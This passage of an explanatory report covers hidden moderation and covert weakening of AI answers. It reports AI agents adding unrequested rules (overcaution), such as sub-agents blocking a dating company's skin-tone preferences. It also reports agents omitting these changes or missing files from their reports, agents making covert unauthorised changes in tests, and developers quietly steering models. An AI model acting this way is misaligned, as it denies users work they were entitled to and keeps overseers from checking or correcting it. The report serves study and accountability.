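effect = (jump in later behaviour at the threshold) / (jump in the probability of the action at the threshold)

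For example, if deletion became 50 percentage points more likely at the threshold and later violations fell by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of deletion would be −0.12 violations per person.

That was in fact the estimate for people without a recent violation. In the week after a deletion, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their comments, compared with an average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. They also posted about 4.6 fewer comments, against an average of 13. Over four weeks, the drop in violations was still statistically significant, but the drop in commenting was not. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on violations or commenting. The data are hard to reconcile with hiding having reduced violations by more than about 0.01 in the first week, which is less than a tenth of the effect of deletion.

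### Was it the notice or the removal?

Because Facebook always combined deletion with a warning, either could explain the result. Deleted comments also had higher scores than hidden ones. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding might have had more effect at a different threshold.

The Nextdoor researchers think the notice explains much of the difference, since people cannot respond to a penalty they don't know about, but they acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their filters with notice added. Some evidence shows that a message can work without any removal. Nextdoor's "Kindness Reminder" asks people to reconsider a comment that looks unkind before they post it. In the company's early tests, which Goldman cites, one in five people who saw it edited their comment, and negative comments fell by 20%. However, the reminder appears while people can still avoid a violation, so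 it differs from a notice that tells them about a penalty afterwards.

Other results from Facebook suggest that removal matters as well. When Facebook deleted a comment from a thread that had no more than 20, other participants later broke the rules less often, even though they had received no warning and saw no sign of the deletion. Removing a provocation may have calmed the discussion, but the comment's author, who was warned, may also have stopped provoking people.

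To separate the two effects, a platform could demote posts as usual but notify a random half of their authors, then check whether notice reduced violations and whether it led people to open new accounts. The Facebook study can't show whether people opened new accounts, because someone who moved their abuse to another account would look reformed. But most of the warned users seem to have kept using their original accounts, because their commenting recovered within weeks.

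### What secrecy costs

One drawback of acting silently is mistrust. Gillespie notes that sex workers who suspect a shadowban have to collect the evidence themselves. A platform that secretly demotes some users also cannot easily convince the others that it hasn't demoted them.

Secrecy can also suppress speech that no rule forbids. Someone who has to guess which phrase caused a demotion may avoid the whole subject instead of rewriting the phrase. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because unwritten posts leave no record. Hojati and Nault's model includes a related effect, in which some highly extreme users leave once they think a shadowban is likely enough.

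Mistakes also last longer when nobody knows to complain or post a corrected version. According to Hojati and Nault, Twitter restricted some accounts only because they were associated with accounts it had already shadowbanned, so one wrong decision could lead to others.

### Where secrecy has support

The case for hiding a measure from its target is strongest when the target is a spam network or a person who repeatedly returns under new names, at least until the target finds out. Secrecy can also be justified to protect someone else. Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can ask search engines to delist some pages about them. Goldman notes that Google cannot tell the affected websites about a delisting, because that could publicise the information the law is meant to make harder to find.

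For other users, the argument from adversaries supports hiding only the details of detection, such as the exact threshold or how quickly the software reacts. A platform can keep these secret and still tell a user that it demoted their post and under which rule. Neither the Nextdoor trials nor the Facebook study shows that demoting an ordinary user's borderline post works better when the user doesn't know. If the platform also wants the user to follow the rules in future, the Facebook results are some reason to tell them.

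## What happens when an AI developer quietly limits its own model?

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, released a model that deliberately gave some users weaker answers without telling them. Its reason for hiding this resembled the platforms' argument about spammers, that people can probe a safeguard they can see. Researchers and developers objected, and within about two days Anthropic apologised and stopped hiding the restriction, but kept it in place.

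### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards for general use; Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Classifiers look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and the development of advanced AI. If a request concerned cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

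Anthropic treated requests about AI development differently. It explained how in the model's system card, a 319-page document on tests and safeguards. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes it. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would still answer the request itself, only less well. They targeted work such as building the software that trains large models or designing chips for machine learning. The passage named three methods:

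- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user cannot see.
- Steering vectors change the model's internal activity as it works. The model represents text as long lists of numbers, and adding a chosen list to them pushes its answers in a particular direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of numbers in or alongside the model and leaves the rest unchanged. A developer can switch this addition on for some requests only.

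A developer can make any of these methods stronger or weaker. With steering, the system replaces an internal state *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets its strength. The passage gave no figure, so even a user who read it could not have known how much worse the answers would be.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much larger for those organisations. If they made up 0.1% of customers, sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, Anthropic would have weakened 30% of the answers they got. If they instead sent ten times as much traffic as the average customer, the share would be 3%.

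Some reports confused the hidden safeguard, which still answered with the model the user had chosen, with the visible one, which switched to another model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* both described the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model. A blog post, *Anthropic apologized for secretly throttling Claude Fable 5*, called the visible safeguard "silent", although it named the event that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, emits at each switch. A user might overlook that event but can look it up, whereas the hidden safeguard produced no switch event.

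### Why Anthropic hid it, and why it stopped

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, explains why the company restricts these requests. Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argues that classifiers stop the people most willing to ignore those terms. A spokesperson also cited national security, telling Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez) that Claude should not help US adversaries optimise their chips.

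*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's apology, which gave a separate reason for not telling users. The company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so it has to make them robust, which takes time. With an invisible safeguard, it could target requests more narrowly, release the model sooner and catch very few harmless requests by mistake.

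A user who sees every refusal can reword a request until it gets through, so a visible classifier also has to catch the rewordings, some of which will resemble innocent requests. But a hidden mistake does more damage than a visible one. Someone who knows that a weaker model has answered can rephrase the question or use another product, while someone who doesn't know may spend days training a model with flawed code. Even if a visible classifier wrongly catches ten times as many harmless requests as a hidden one, the hidden classifier does more harm overall if each of its mistakes is more than ten times as harmful to the user.

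In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the Fortune journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) collected the critics' objections, some of which concerned the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, was appalled at losing access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it made people more likely to believe that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

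Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared that researchers developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Anthropic said the safeguards would not affect the vast majority of AI research. But because the safeguards weakened answers in secret, medical researchers could not check whether their own work was affected.

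Anthropic announced the change on 10 June, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It now passes flagged requests in its apps to an Opus model and tells the user which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude by default get a refusal with a reason, but they can set up an automatic fallback instead. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

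This answered the objection to secrecy but not Howard's objection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was satisfied. He argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction and that hiding it had been the serious mistake. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

The new safeguard is also binary, since either Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 answers each request in the apps. This makes its effect on performance easier to estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, the system card reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards, 84.3% for Fable 5 with them, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. A safeguard triggered in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, after which Opus 4.8 finished the task. The 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reflects all the classifiers together, not just the one for AI development, but users at least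 know which models to compare.

### Why a user could not have identified the cause

A poor answer can result from a hard question, a bug, a setting the company changed to save time or money, or the company's deliberate weakening of the answer. Claude users had already been through two long disputes about which of these they were seeing.

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Three separate bugs caused this, and in the worst hour they affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice (The Decoder's *Anthropic explains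 recent Claude quality drop*). It also said in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors".

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes.

| Period in 2026 | What changed | Was it deliberate? |
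|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default effort, which controls how long Claude reasons, from high to medium | Yes, to reduce delays; Anthropic expected slightly lower quality |
| 26 March to 10 April | Claude lost its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, and seemed forgetful | No, it was a bug in a change meant to clear old reasoning once |
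| 16 to 20 April | An instruction told Claude to keep its messages very short | Yes, but the loss of coding quality was unintended |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had all the records, but at first it could not reproduce the problems or easily tell the reports apart from normal variation in feedback.

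Many users suspected Anthropic of saving computing power because demand had outgrown its supply, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it, and linked this to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from view without reducing it. Anthropic's later findings confirmed the decline users had noticed, but not the theory about a shortage of computing power.

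Many users also complained that Anthropic had not highlighted the lower default, though Cherny said a pop-up in Claude Code had told them about it. Anthropic later made the setting more prominent, and most users left it at medium. Users could raise it again in Claude Code, an option nobody had with the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

Chatbot users have one advantage over authors on social media, because they can repeat a request many times. But detecting a small decline still takes a lot of testing. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of a user's coding tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the user would need about 2,940 attempts before the change and as many after it. Detecting a fall to 60% would take about 80 on each side. Neither result would identify the cause. To test for a safeguard aimed at AI development, the user could send pairs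 of similar tasks, one related to AI development and one not, and see whether Claude's performance fell only on the first kind. They would have to suspect a hidden safeguard already and make sure that the tasks were equally hard.

In its post about the 2026 complaints, Anthropic again wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". About seven weeks after it finished fixing those problems, it released Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to degrade the model's performance on some requests. This does not make the earlier denial false, but users now have less reason to rule out a deliberate cause the next time answers get worse.

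### How OpenAI reroutes requests

OpenAI has limited some ChatGPT answers by passing requests to a different model. In September 2025 it began testing a system that could do this mid-conversation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first presented the idea as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress" but then described it as covering any sensitive or emotional topic. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system judged each message separately and switched models only temporarily. According to a statement quoted in Willison (2025), ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

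Turley gave this explanation after subscribers who had chosen a particular model, often GPT-4o, complained that they could not turn the rerouting off or easily see when it happened (TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*). One participant in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported that the desktop version had a small icon that named GPT-5 when the user hovered over it, and that the mobile app showed nothing.

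OpenAI said the substitute models were designed to handle such conversations with extra care, and they may well give someone in distress a better answer. The complaint was that OpenAI had replaced the model the user had chosen, which differs from deliberately weakening an answer.

The case of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is closer to that of Fable 5. On 12 February 2026, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, and turned on its logs. The logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering requests meant for the newer GPT-5.3-Codex, as the subscriber reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). OpenAI was using classifiers to flag suspicious cybersecurity work and sending the flagged requests to the older model.

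By late April, Codex displayed a notice when this happened, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), which also describes dozens of reports from developers whose legitimate work had triggered the classifier. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything an account sent until the user cleared the flags through a vetting programme or the restriction ended. For some requests to its later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI tells users that extra safety checks may take time and that they can retry with a faster but possibly less capable model.

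The February subscriber could identify the cause because rerouting changes the model's name in the log. The same check would not have revealed a weakened answer from Fable 5. So OpenAI's rerouting was easier to detect than Anthropic's hidden safeguard, even before OpenAI added the notice.

### Promises about training and changes made afterwards

AI developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic uses its own, Claude's Constitution, as a guide in training. It says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming).

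*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the Fable 5 episode exposed a gap in such promises. A developer can train a model to be open about its limits and then counteract that training at inference time, when the model is answering a request, without changing the training goal. The paper warns that a developer could use the same techniques to make a model less honest on a sensitive subject, or to make it favour a company or government. The developer could target a small group or even one person, and governments might press it to do so.

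The technical part of this argument is sound. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same trained model, but they respond differently to a request about cybersecurity because of what Anthropic has added to one of them. Knowing how Anthropic trained the model is therefore not enough to predict what response a user will get.

It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its own constitution, and Forethought says only that it "plausibly" did. The clause describes how Claude should behave, and Anthropic could answer that the company had reduced Claude's ability to answer well, so Claude did not decide to underperform. That distinction would matter little to users, because the clause is meant to keep them from relying on answers that are secretly worse than they could be. If the constitution governs only the model's choices, the developer can still produce the same result by other means.

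The line between training and later changes is also less sharp than the argument implies. Light fine-tuning, one of the three methods in the original system card, is a kind of training, even though a developer may apply its results only to certain requests. A developer could also train a model from the start to behave differently when it encounters a particular phrase. And many changes at inference time are harmless, such as adding today's date to a prompt. Forethought is concerned about hidden changes that apply only under certain conditions, which are hard to find because a tester who never triggers those conditions will see the model behave as promised.

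The quality problems of 2025 and 2026 support Forethought's claim that outsiders would find such changes hard to detect, since Anthropic needed weeks to find those faults even though it was looking for them. In the Fable 5 case, the backlash began with a paragraph that Anthropic had published, so critics did not need to detect the safeguard from the model's answers. The episode shows that disclosure can lead to a quick correction, but it is no evidence that anyone would have discovered the safeguard without disclosure. It is also no evidence that developers have secretly made models politically biased, a possibility Forethought raises.

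### Which laws apply to a weakened answer?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it generates text but can also search the web in response to a prompt.

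Designation as a search engine does not by itself entitle ChatGPT's users to a statement of reasons when OpenAI weakens an answer. Article 17 binds hosting services, which store information at their users' request, and a search engine is not automatically a host. ChatGPT might count as one for some functions, such as storing conversations. Even then, the article's rule on demotion protects the visibility of information that the user provided, whereas the model produces the answer.

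A user could instead rely on another part of Article 17, which also requires a host to give reasons when it suspends its service "in whole or in part" because the user's information breaks its terms. The user would argue that a prompt is information they provided and that withholding the chosen model suspends part of the service. This argument is fairly plausible if a company reroutes everything an account sends, but much weaker if the chosen model still answers, only 10% less well. The designation does not settle the point, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions it raises to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

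The DSA's other duties are a better fit. Article 14 covers search engines as well as hosts, so OpenAI's terms should describe the restrictions it places on what users submit. OpenAI must also assess the systemic risks of ChatGPT and pay for a yearly independent audit, which could examine hidden changes even if no user has complained. The Commission did not designate Claude, so the risk assessment and audit duties do not apply to it.

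Data protection law covers both companies, but one weakened answer would rarely affect a person significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The right of access may be more useful. Mekić obtained the labels X had attached to his account, and a Claude or ChatGPT user could ask for any flags a classifier has attached to theirs. A company that pays for Claude has no such right under the GDPR.

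Paying customers might also argue, under their contract or consumer law, that they paid for a named model and got a deliberately impaired one, much as the Amsterdam court found that X had not delivered what Mekić paid for. In the United States, the FTC could compare a hidden safeguard with a public statement that the company never degrades its models on purpose. Anthropic could point to its system card, and the FTC would have to decide whether a paragraph in a 319-page document was enough to correct the impression left by that statement.

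The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for businesses that build on them. A general warning might satisfy that duty, but businesses still would not know which answers the developer had weakened.

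## What if an AI agent itself makes small, unannounced changes?

An AI agent makes many choices during one task, and the user usually sees only the result. Anthropic deliberately built the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, but an agent can also depart from a user's wishes without its developer planning it. The agent may leave out an option, add a rule or fail to mention a problem.

### What an approval step covers

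The usual safeguard is to have a person approve certain steps. The agent works alone until it reaches a listed action, such as making a payment or deleting a file. It then shows the person what it is about to do and waits for a yes or no. This suits actions that are expensive or hard to undo, because the person can prevent the harm by saying no.

Early users of Claude Code were asked to approve many of its steps. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often said no, for example to ask whether Claude had checked a particular file. Agents now do much more on their own initiative. Willison describes how Claude Fable 5, while investigating a bug in a web page, wrote a small web application and ran it as a local server to collect measurements. That was useful, but an approval list covers only the kinds of steps someone thought to include.

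Suppose a company asks an agent to buy 10,000 boxes. The agent finds 200 suppliers and proceeds as follows:

1. It drops 110 suppliers that do not publish their prices, leaving 90.
2. It drops 60 that have fewer than 50 customer reviews, leaving 30.
3. It scores those 30 on price, delivery time and ratings, and keeps the top five.
4. It shows the five to a manager, who picks the cheapest, at €10,400, and approves the payment.

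A firm with 40 reviews would have supplied equally good boxes for €9,000, but the agent dropped it in the second step. The manager may have checked the payment carefully, yet nobody asked the manager whether the number of reviews mattered.

One way to measure the agent's share of the choice is to count halvings of the list. Narrowing 200 suppliers to one takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, halvings. The agent cut the list to five, which took log₂(200/5), or about 5.3 halvings, and the manager did the other 2.3. By this measure the agent made about 70% of the choice, although the company will record the manager as the decision-maker.

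The third step also allows a graded intervention. If the agent cuts a supplier's score by 5%, from 88 to 83.6, that supplier can lose its place on the list to one that scored 84. The first supplier is less likely to notice than a demoted author, who can watch a view count, because it just doesn't receive an order from a company it may never have heard of.

### The dispute over Claude in November 2026

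On 24 November 2026 the developer Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models used for machine learning research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Schirano had written a set of instructions called "DoNotSabotage" to send such work to other companies' models.

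Another developer, who posts as Astropulse, compared an image model built with Claude after 24,000 training steps to one built with Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000. Astropulse then had Gemini Neon inspect other projects and concluded that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude sabotages AI research after viral claims* (2026) reports that removing Claude's changes made one model run 1.6 times faster.

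These reports show that some developers got poor results, but not why. A model may have written slow code on purpose or because it could do no better, and comparing one project from each model is weak evidence of how the models usually perform.

Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when serving them. Arbus thought some of the reports showed what Anthropic calls "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. Users can ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and Anthropic said it was working to reduce the problem.

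Anthropic had, however, disclosed that it limited some of Claude's research skills. Its launch post of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), explained that the company had done this during training to avoid speeding up AI development (quoted in Breunig, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, 2026). Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of an older model, Opus 5.5, in areas "including" optimising kernels (small programs that run on AI chips) and improving language model architectures. For a few topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, Anthropic openly passes the request to Opus 5. It said that ordinary machine learning research was unaffected.

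Anthropic announced this graded limit and gave a baseline, so a customer who suspects that Fable 5.2 is underperforming on kernels can compare it with Opus 5.5. But the announcement introduces the affected areas with the word "including", so the list may be incomplete, and a customer cannot tell from the post whether the limit explains a particular bad answer. Breunig notes that a benchmark of AI development ranks Fable 5.2 below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. That ranking is consistent with limited skills but does not show that Claude plants faults in people's code.

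### A rule that Keeper's engineers had not asked for

The most detailed complaint came from Jake Kozloski, the chief executive of Keeper, a dating company. Kozloski said an audit run with Gemini 4 Neon had found that Claude secretly added rules to Keeper's software to ignore members' preferences about skin tone. He also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimates IQ, but was still assembling evidence for that claim. Faisal (2026), in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*, sets out the logs and messages that Kozloski published:

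- On 15 October an engineer told Claude to benchmark every preference about looks that members had stated, and named hair colour, eye colour and skin tone.
- On 20 October Keeper's head of machine learning asked for both members' ethnicities to be included in the model that predicts attraction, and Claude agreed. An hour later a sub-agent, a helper that handles part of a task, labelled ethnicity a protected trait and blocked its use unless the company's leaders approved. About half an hour after that, a second sub-agent extended the block to skin tone.
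- On 22 October Claude recorded that the restriction would stand unless the head of machine learning objected. It then left skin tone out of a shortened update to the company's leaders. Later that day it told an engineer that skin-tone preferences should stay, while another sub-agent was removing them.
- On 19 November Claude drafted an update confirming that all stated preferences worked, without mentioning the exclusions.

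If these records are complete, Keeper had a kind of approval step in which silence counted as consent. The update that could have prompted an objection to the rule on skin tone did not mention the rule. Each change also looked like a small refinement of the one before, and the switch from using ethnicity to blocking it took about an hour.

The change affected more than skin tone. When a test member marked both light skin and blue eyes as very important, the software discarded the whole entry, including the eye colour. Keeper estimated that about 6.5% of members who had written preferences about looks had them discarded. Those members were even less likely than Keeper to discover the change, because they saw only their matches, and a disappointing match is normal on any dating service.

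All of this evidence comes from Kozloski, who offered to show the material to independent researchers. Some users objected to the product itself, and one mocked it as a "race and iq based dating app". Someone who shares that view might want Claude to refuse the work, but an open refusal would have let Keeper change its plans or use another tool. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) recounts that Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, made a similar distinction in an answer to Arbus. Sweeney called it sabotage to silently degrade work that competes with one's own business, and considered openly stated refusals a different matter, though not a good one.

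"Overcaution" is a plausible explanation for why the rules in the Keeper logs grew stricter as one sub-agent built on another's work. If it is correct, Anthropic did not intend the result, as some have charged, but the change is still just as hard for a customer to find.

### Why a confession proves little

Schirano said Claude would admit "it was a mistake" when confronted. Breunig warns against relying on such admissions, because a model facing an angry user after a long, disappointing session will almost always apologise, even if its choice was good. Anyone can test this by pretending to be angry about work that went well.

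A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that Claude deliberately spoiled a project. Suppose also that Claude would confess 95% of the time if it had done so and 90% of the time if it had not. After a confession, the probability is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

The confession is weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent model would probably have confessed too. A model also writes the account of its motives in response to the question, so the account may not match whatever produced the earlier code. Asking can still help if the answer points to something checkable. Breunig has found that asking often turns up a forgotten remark from hundreds of lines earlier.

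Breunig's experience offers a less sinister explanation for some complaints. During experiments, Claude treated offhand remarks as instructions and silently changed several variables before the next run. Breunig then had to find and redo the changes. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed this. GPT and GLM models had caused similar trouble, so the problem was not specific to Claude or to Anthropic's commercial interests.

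The dispute resembles users' suspicions that a platform has shadowbanned them. In both cases, a user gets a worse result than expected, has no baseline for comparison, and suspects a hidden rule, which the company denies. People distrusted Anthropic's denial partly because the company had hidden a real restriction in June.

Developers, however, have much better evidence than authors on social media do. They have the code and can compare versions line by line, and an agent's logs may show when it added a rule. Kozloski could therefore point to specific changes, which a demoted author cannot do. But someone has to check the code and logs, and an agent can produce more work than its user can review. The first restriction in Keeper's logs is dated 20 October, more than five weeks before Kozloski published his accusations.

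### A test of whether the description of a task matters

In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), Xinya Du tried to measure the alleged effect. Du gave three groups of Claude Code sessions the same tasks. The first group got only the tasks, the second was also told that the code would become training data for a new model, and the third was told both this and that no human would review the code.

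In the main task, Claude had to write faster kernels for parts of AI models. A kernel succeeded if it gave correct results and ran faster than the standard software. In the first experiment, which covered eight model architectures, the success rate was 92% with the plain task and 69% with the full description, a relative fall of 25%. When Du repeated the test with 36 other architectures, the relative fall was 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better. The second result is therefore compatible with either a serious decline or none.

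The extra effort was more consistent. On a second task, repairing a planted bug in a program that trains a small language model, every session found the same fix, but the average number of turns rose from 4.8 to 5.7. KIberblick reports that in the first kernel experiment, 39% of the sessions with the full description hit the 20-minute limit, compared with 5% of the plain ones. Deliberate underperformance would more naturally lead to less work. Claude may have been checking its code more thoroughly, though Du leaves the cause open.

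The test has limitations that matter for the dispute. It used Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.2, the model whose research skills Anthropic had limited. In the first experiment, Claude could have read comments about the study's purpose in the checking script. The bug was also easy enough for every session to fix, so that task could hardly reveal a small loss of quality.

*Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Du later expanded the study to 855 sessions and added a description in which a named engineer reviews every line. Zafar, who builds tools for agents, thinks the grading is the study's most useful feature because it used automated tests to determine whether the code worked and ignored Claude's own report.

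### Omissions and uneven quality

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

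Suppose a manager asks an agent for a company's annual sales, and the file for one month is missing. If the agent adds up the other 11 months and doesn't mention the gap, the total will be about 8% too low in a typical year. The manager can approve the report but has no reason to question it. The agent doesn't need a motive for this to happen.

Agents that act against their instructions often admit it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated research project to which the agent had objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro made covert changes in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20, and the other ten models did so in none of their 200 runs. Agents made unauthorised changes and disclosed them in 88 of the 240 runs. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would provoke such behaviour, so these counts do not estimate how often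 it happens in real work. They do show that agents can act without permission and not hide it, so an honest report at the end helps with concealment but not with the unauthorised action itself.

Quality can also vary with the subject of a request. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the prompt contained nothing politically sensitive, and in 27.2% when the prompt placed an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the pattern was more likely a side effect of training than the result of a deliberate instruction to write bad code. The company sells protection against such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The model it tested dates from January 2025, so the figures are weak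 evidence about current models.

A customer would struggle to find a difference of that size. They would need about 410 programs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A company in Tibet that ordered one program would see only whether that program was secure.

### Biased shortlists

The supplier example could happen with shopping agents even if they had no rule against a supplier. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had models choose products in a mock online shop while varying prices, ratings, labels and positions on the page. The models were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. They also favoured certain positions, which differed between models, so a seller could lose orders because its customers' agents had switched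 models.

Hiring software can have biases that an employer would not think to check for. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to favour CVs they wrote. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. For example, if 10% of the people who wrote their own CVs were shortlisted, 12.3% to 16% of those who used the model would be.

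A recruiter who approved such a shortlist would see qualified people and no sign of a problem. American discrimination law would not directly help, because people who write their own CVs are not a protected group. These studies measure preferences in controlled tests, and an employer or shop could reduce the effect with clear criteria. The studies are stronger evidence of bias than the complaints about Claude because they held the quality of the options constant, which provided a baseline.

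### Small hidden steps do not always add up

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested whether an AI system could change people's opinions gradually and in secret. In the experiment, which had 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

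This is good evidence against the assumption that hidden influence is more powerful because people cannot resist what they don't notice. It also weakens the inference from Chen and Zaman's simulation of selective shadowbans, which assumed a rule for how posts persuade people. The experiment measured how real people responded, though it tested arguments in a chatbot's answers and not the hiding of posts.

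The finding does not apply to agents that change the work itself. The chatbot could affect the outcome only by persuading someone, while the rule in Keeper's software discarded preferences whether or not anyone agreed with it. Dropping a supplier from a list also takes full effect immediately.

### Does the EU's AI Act need a discrete decision?

Three articles of the AI Act bear on such cases, and they differ in what has to happen before they apply.

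| Article | What triggers it | Must there be a discrete decision? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, on manipulation | An AI system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Yes, by the person it influences | Since 2 February 2025 |
| 14, on human oversight | A company supplies a high-risk AI system | No | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
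| 86, on explanation | An organisation relies on a high-risk system's output for a decision that significantly affects someone | Yes, by the organisation | Since 2 August 2026, with the complication described below |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. The ban can cover a system that acts gradually, and the Act's preamble recognises that harm may accumulate over time. But the effect on the person must be substantial. A covert chatbot that moves opinion by 1 point would be hard to bring under the ban, since few users could show that they had decided anything differently or suffered significant harm.

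Article 14 fits continuous action best because its requirements don't depend on individual decisions. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them throughout their use, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A provider might still try to comply by adding an approval button at the end, which would repeat the problem with the 200 suppliers. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it.

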